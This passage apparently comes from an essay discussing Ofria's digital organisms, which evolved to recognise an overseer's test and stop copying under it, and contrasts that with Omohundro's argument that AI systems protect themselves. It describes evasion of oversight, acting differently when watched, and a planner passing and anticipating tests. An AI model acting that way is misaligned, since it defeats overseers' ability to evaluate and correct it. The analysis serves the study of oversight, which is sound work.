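Ofria's digital organisms are only an apparent exception to the first of these omissions. They evolved to stop copying whenever they recognised his test, and they scored better by avoiding removal. *The Selfish Machine* separates two arguments that AI systems might protect themselves. Omohundro's argument, that survival helps with almost any goal, does not apply to the organisms. The argument that does apply is that AI systems may be subject to natural selection, which favours whatever survives, with or without a goal.

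When the overseer changes the test, an evolving population adapts more slowly than a planner could. Omohundro points out that evolution can remove only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving system would look for all possible weaknesses in advance. In Ofria's experiment, copying rates stayed level for a while before they rose, because the trick had to appear by mutation and then spread. If a population has 1,000 births per generation and one birth in 100,000 carries the trick, the first carrier takes about 100 generations to appear on average. When Ofria randomised the inputs, the old trick stopped working and a new one had to evolve. A planner that understood the test could pass it the first time and prepare for the next version before Ofria wrote it.

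A test that decided which organisms survived was enough to produce evasion. The organisms are therefore not an early case of the argument about goals and off switches, but they show that the argument does not predict every case of evasion. An overseer who has made sure that a system cannot plan still has to ask what the test selects for.
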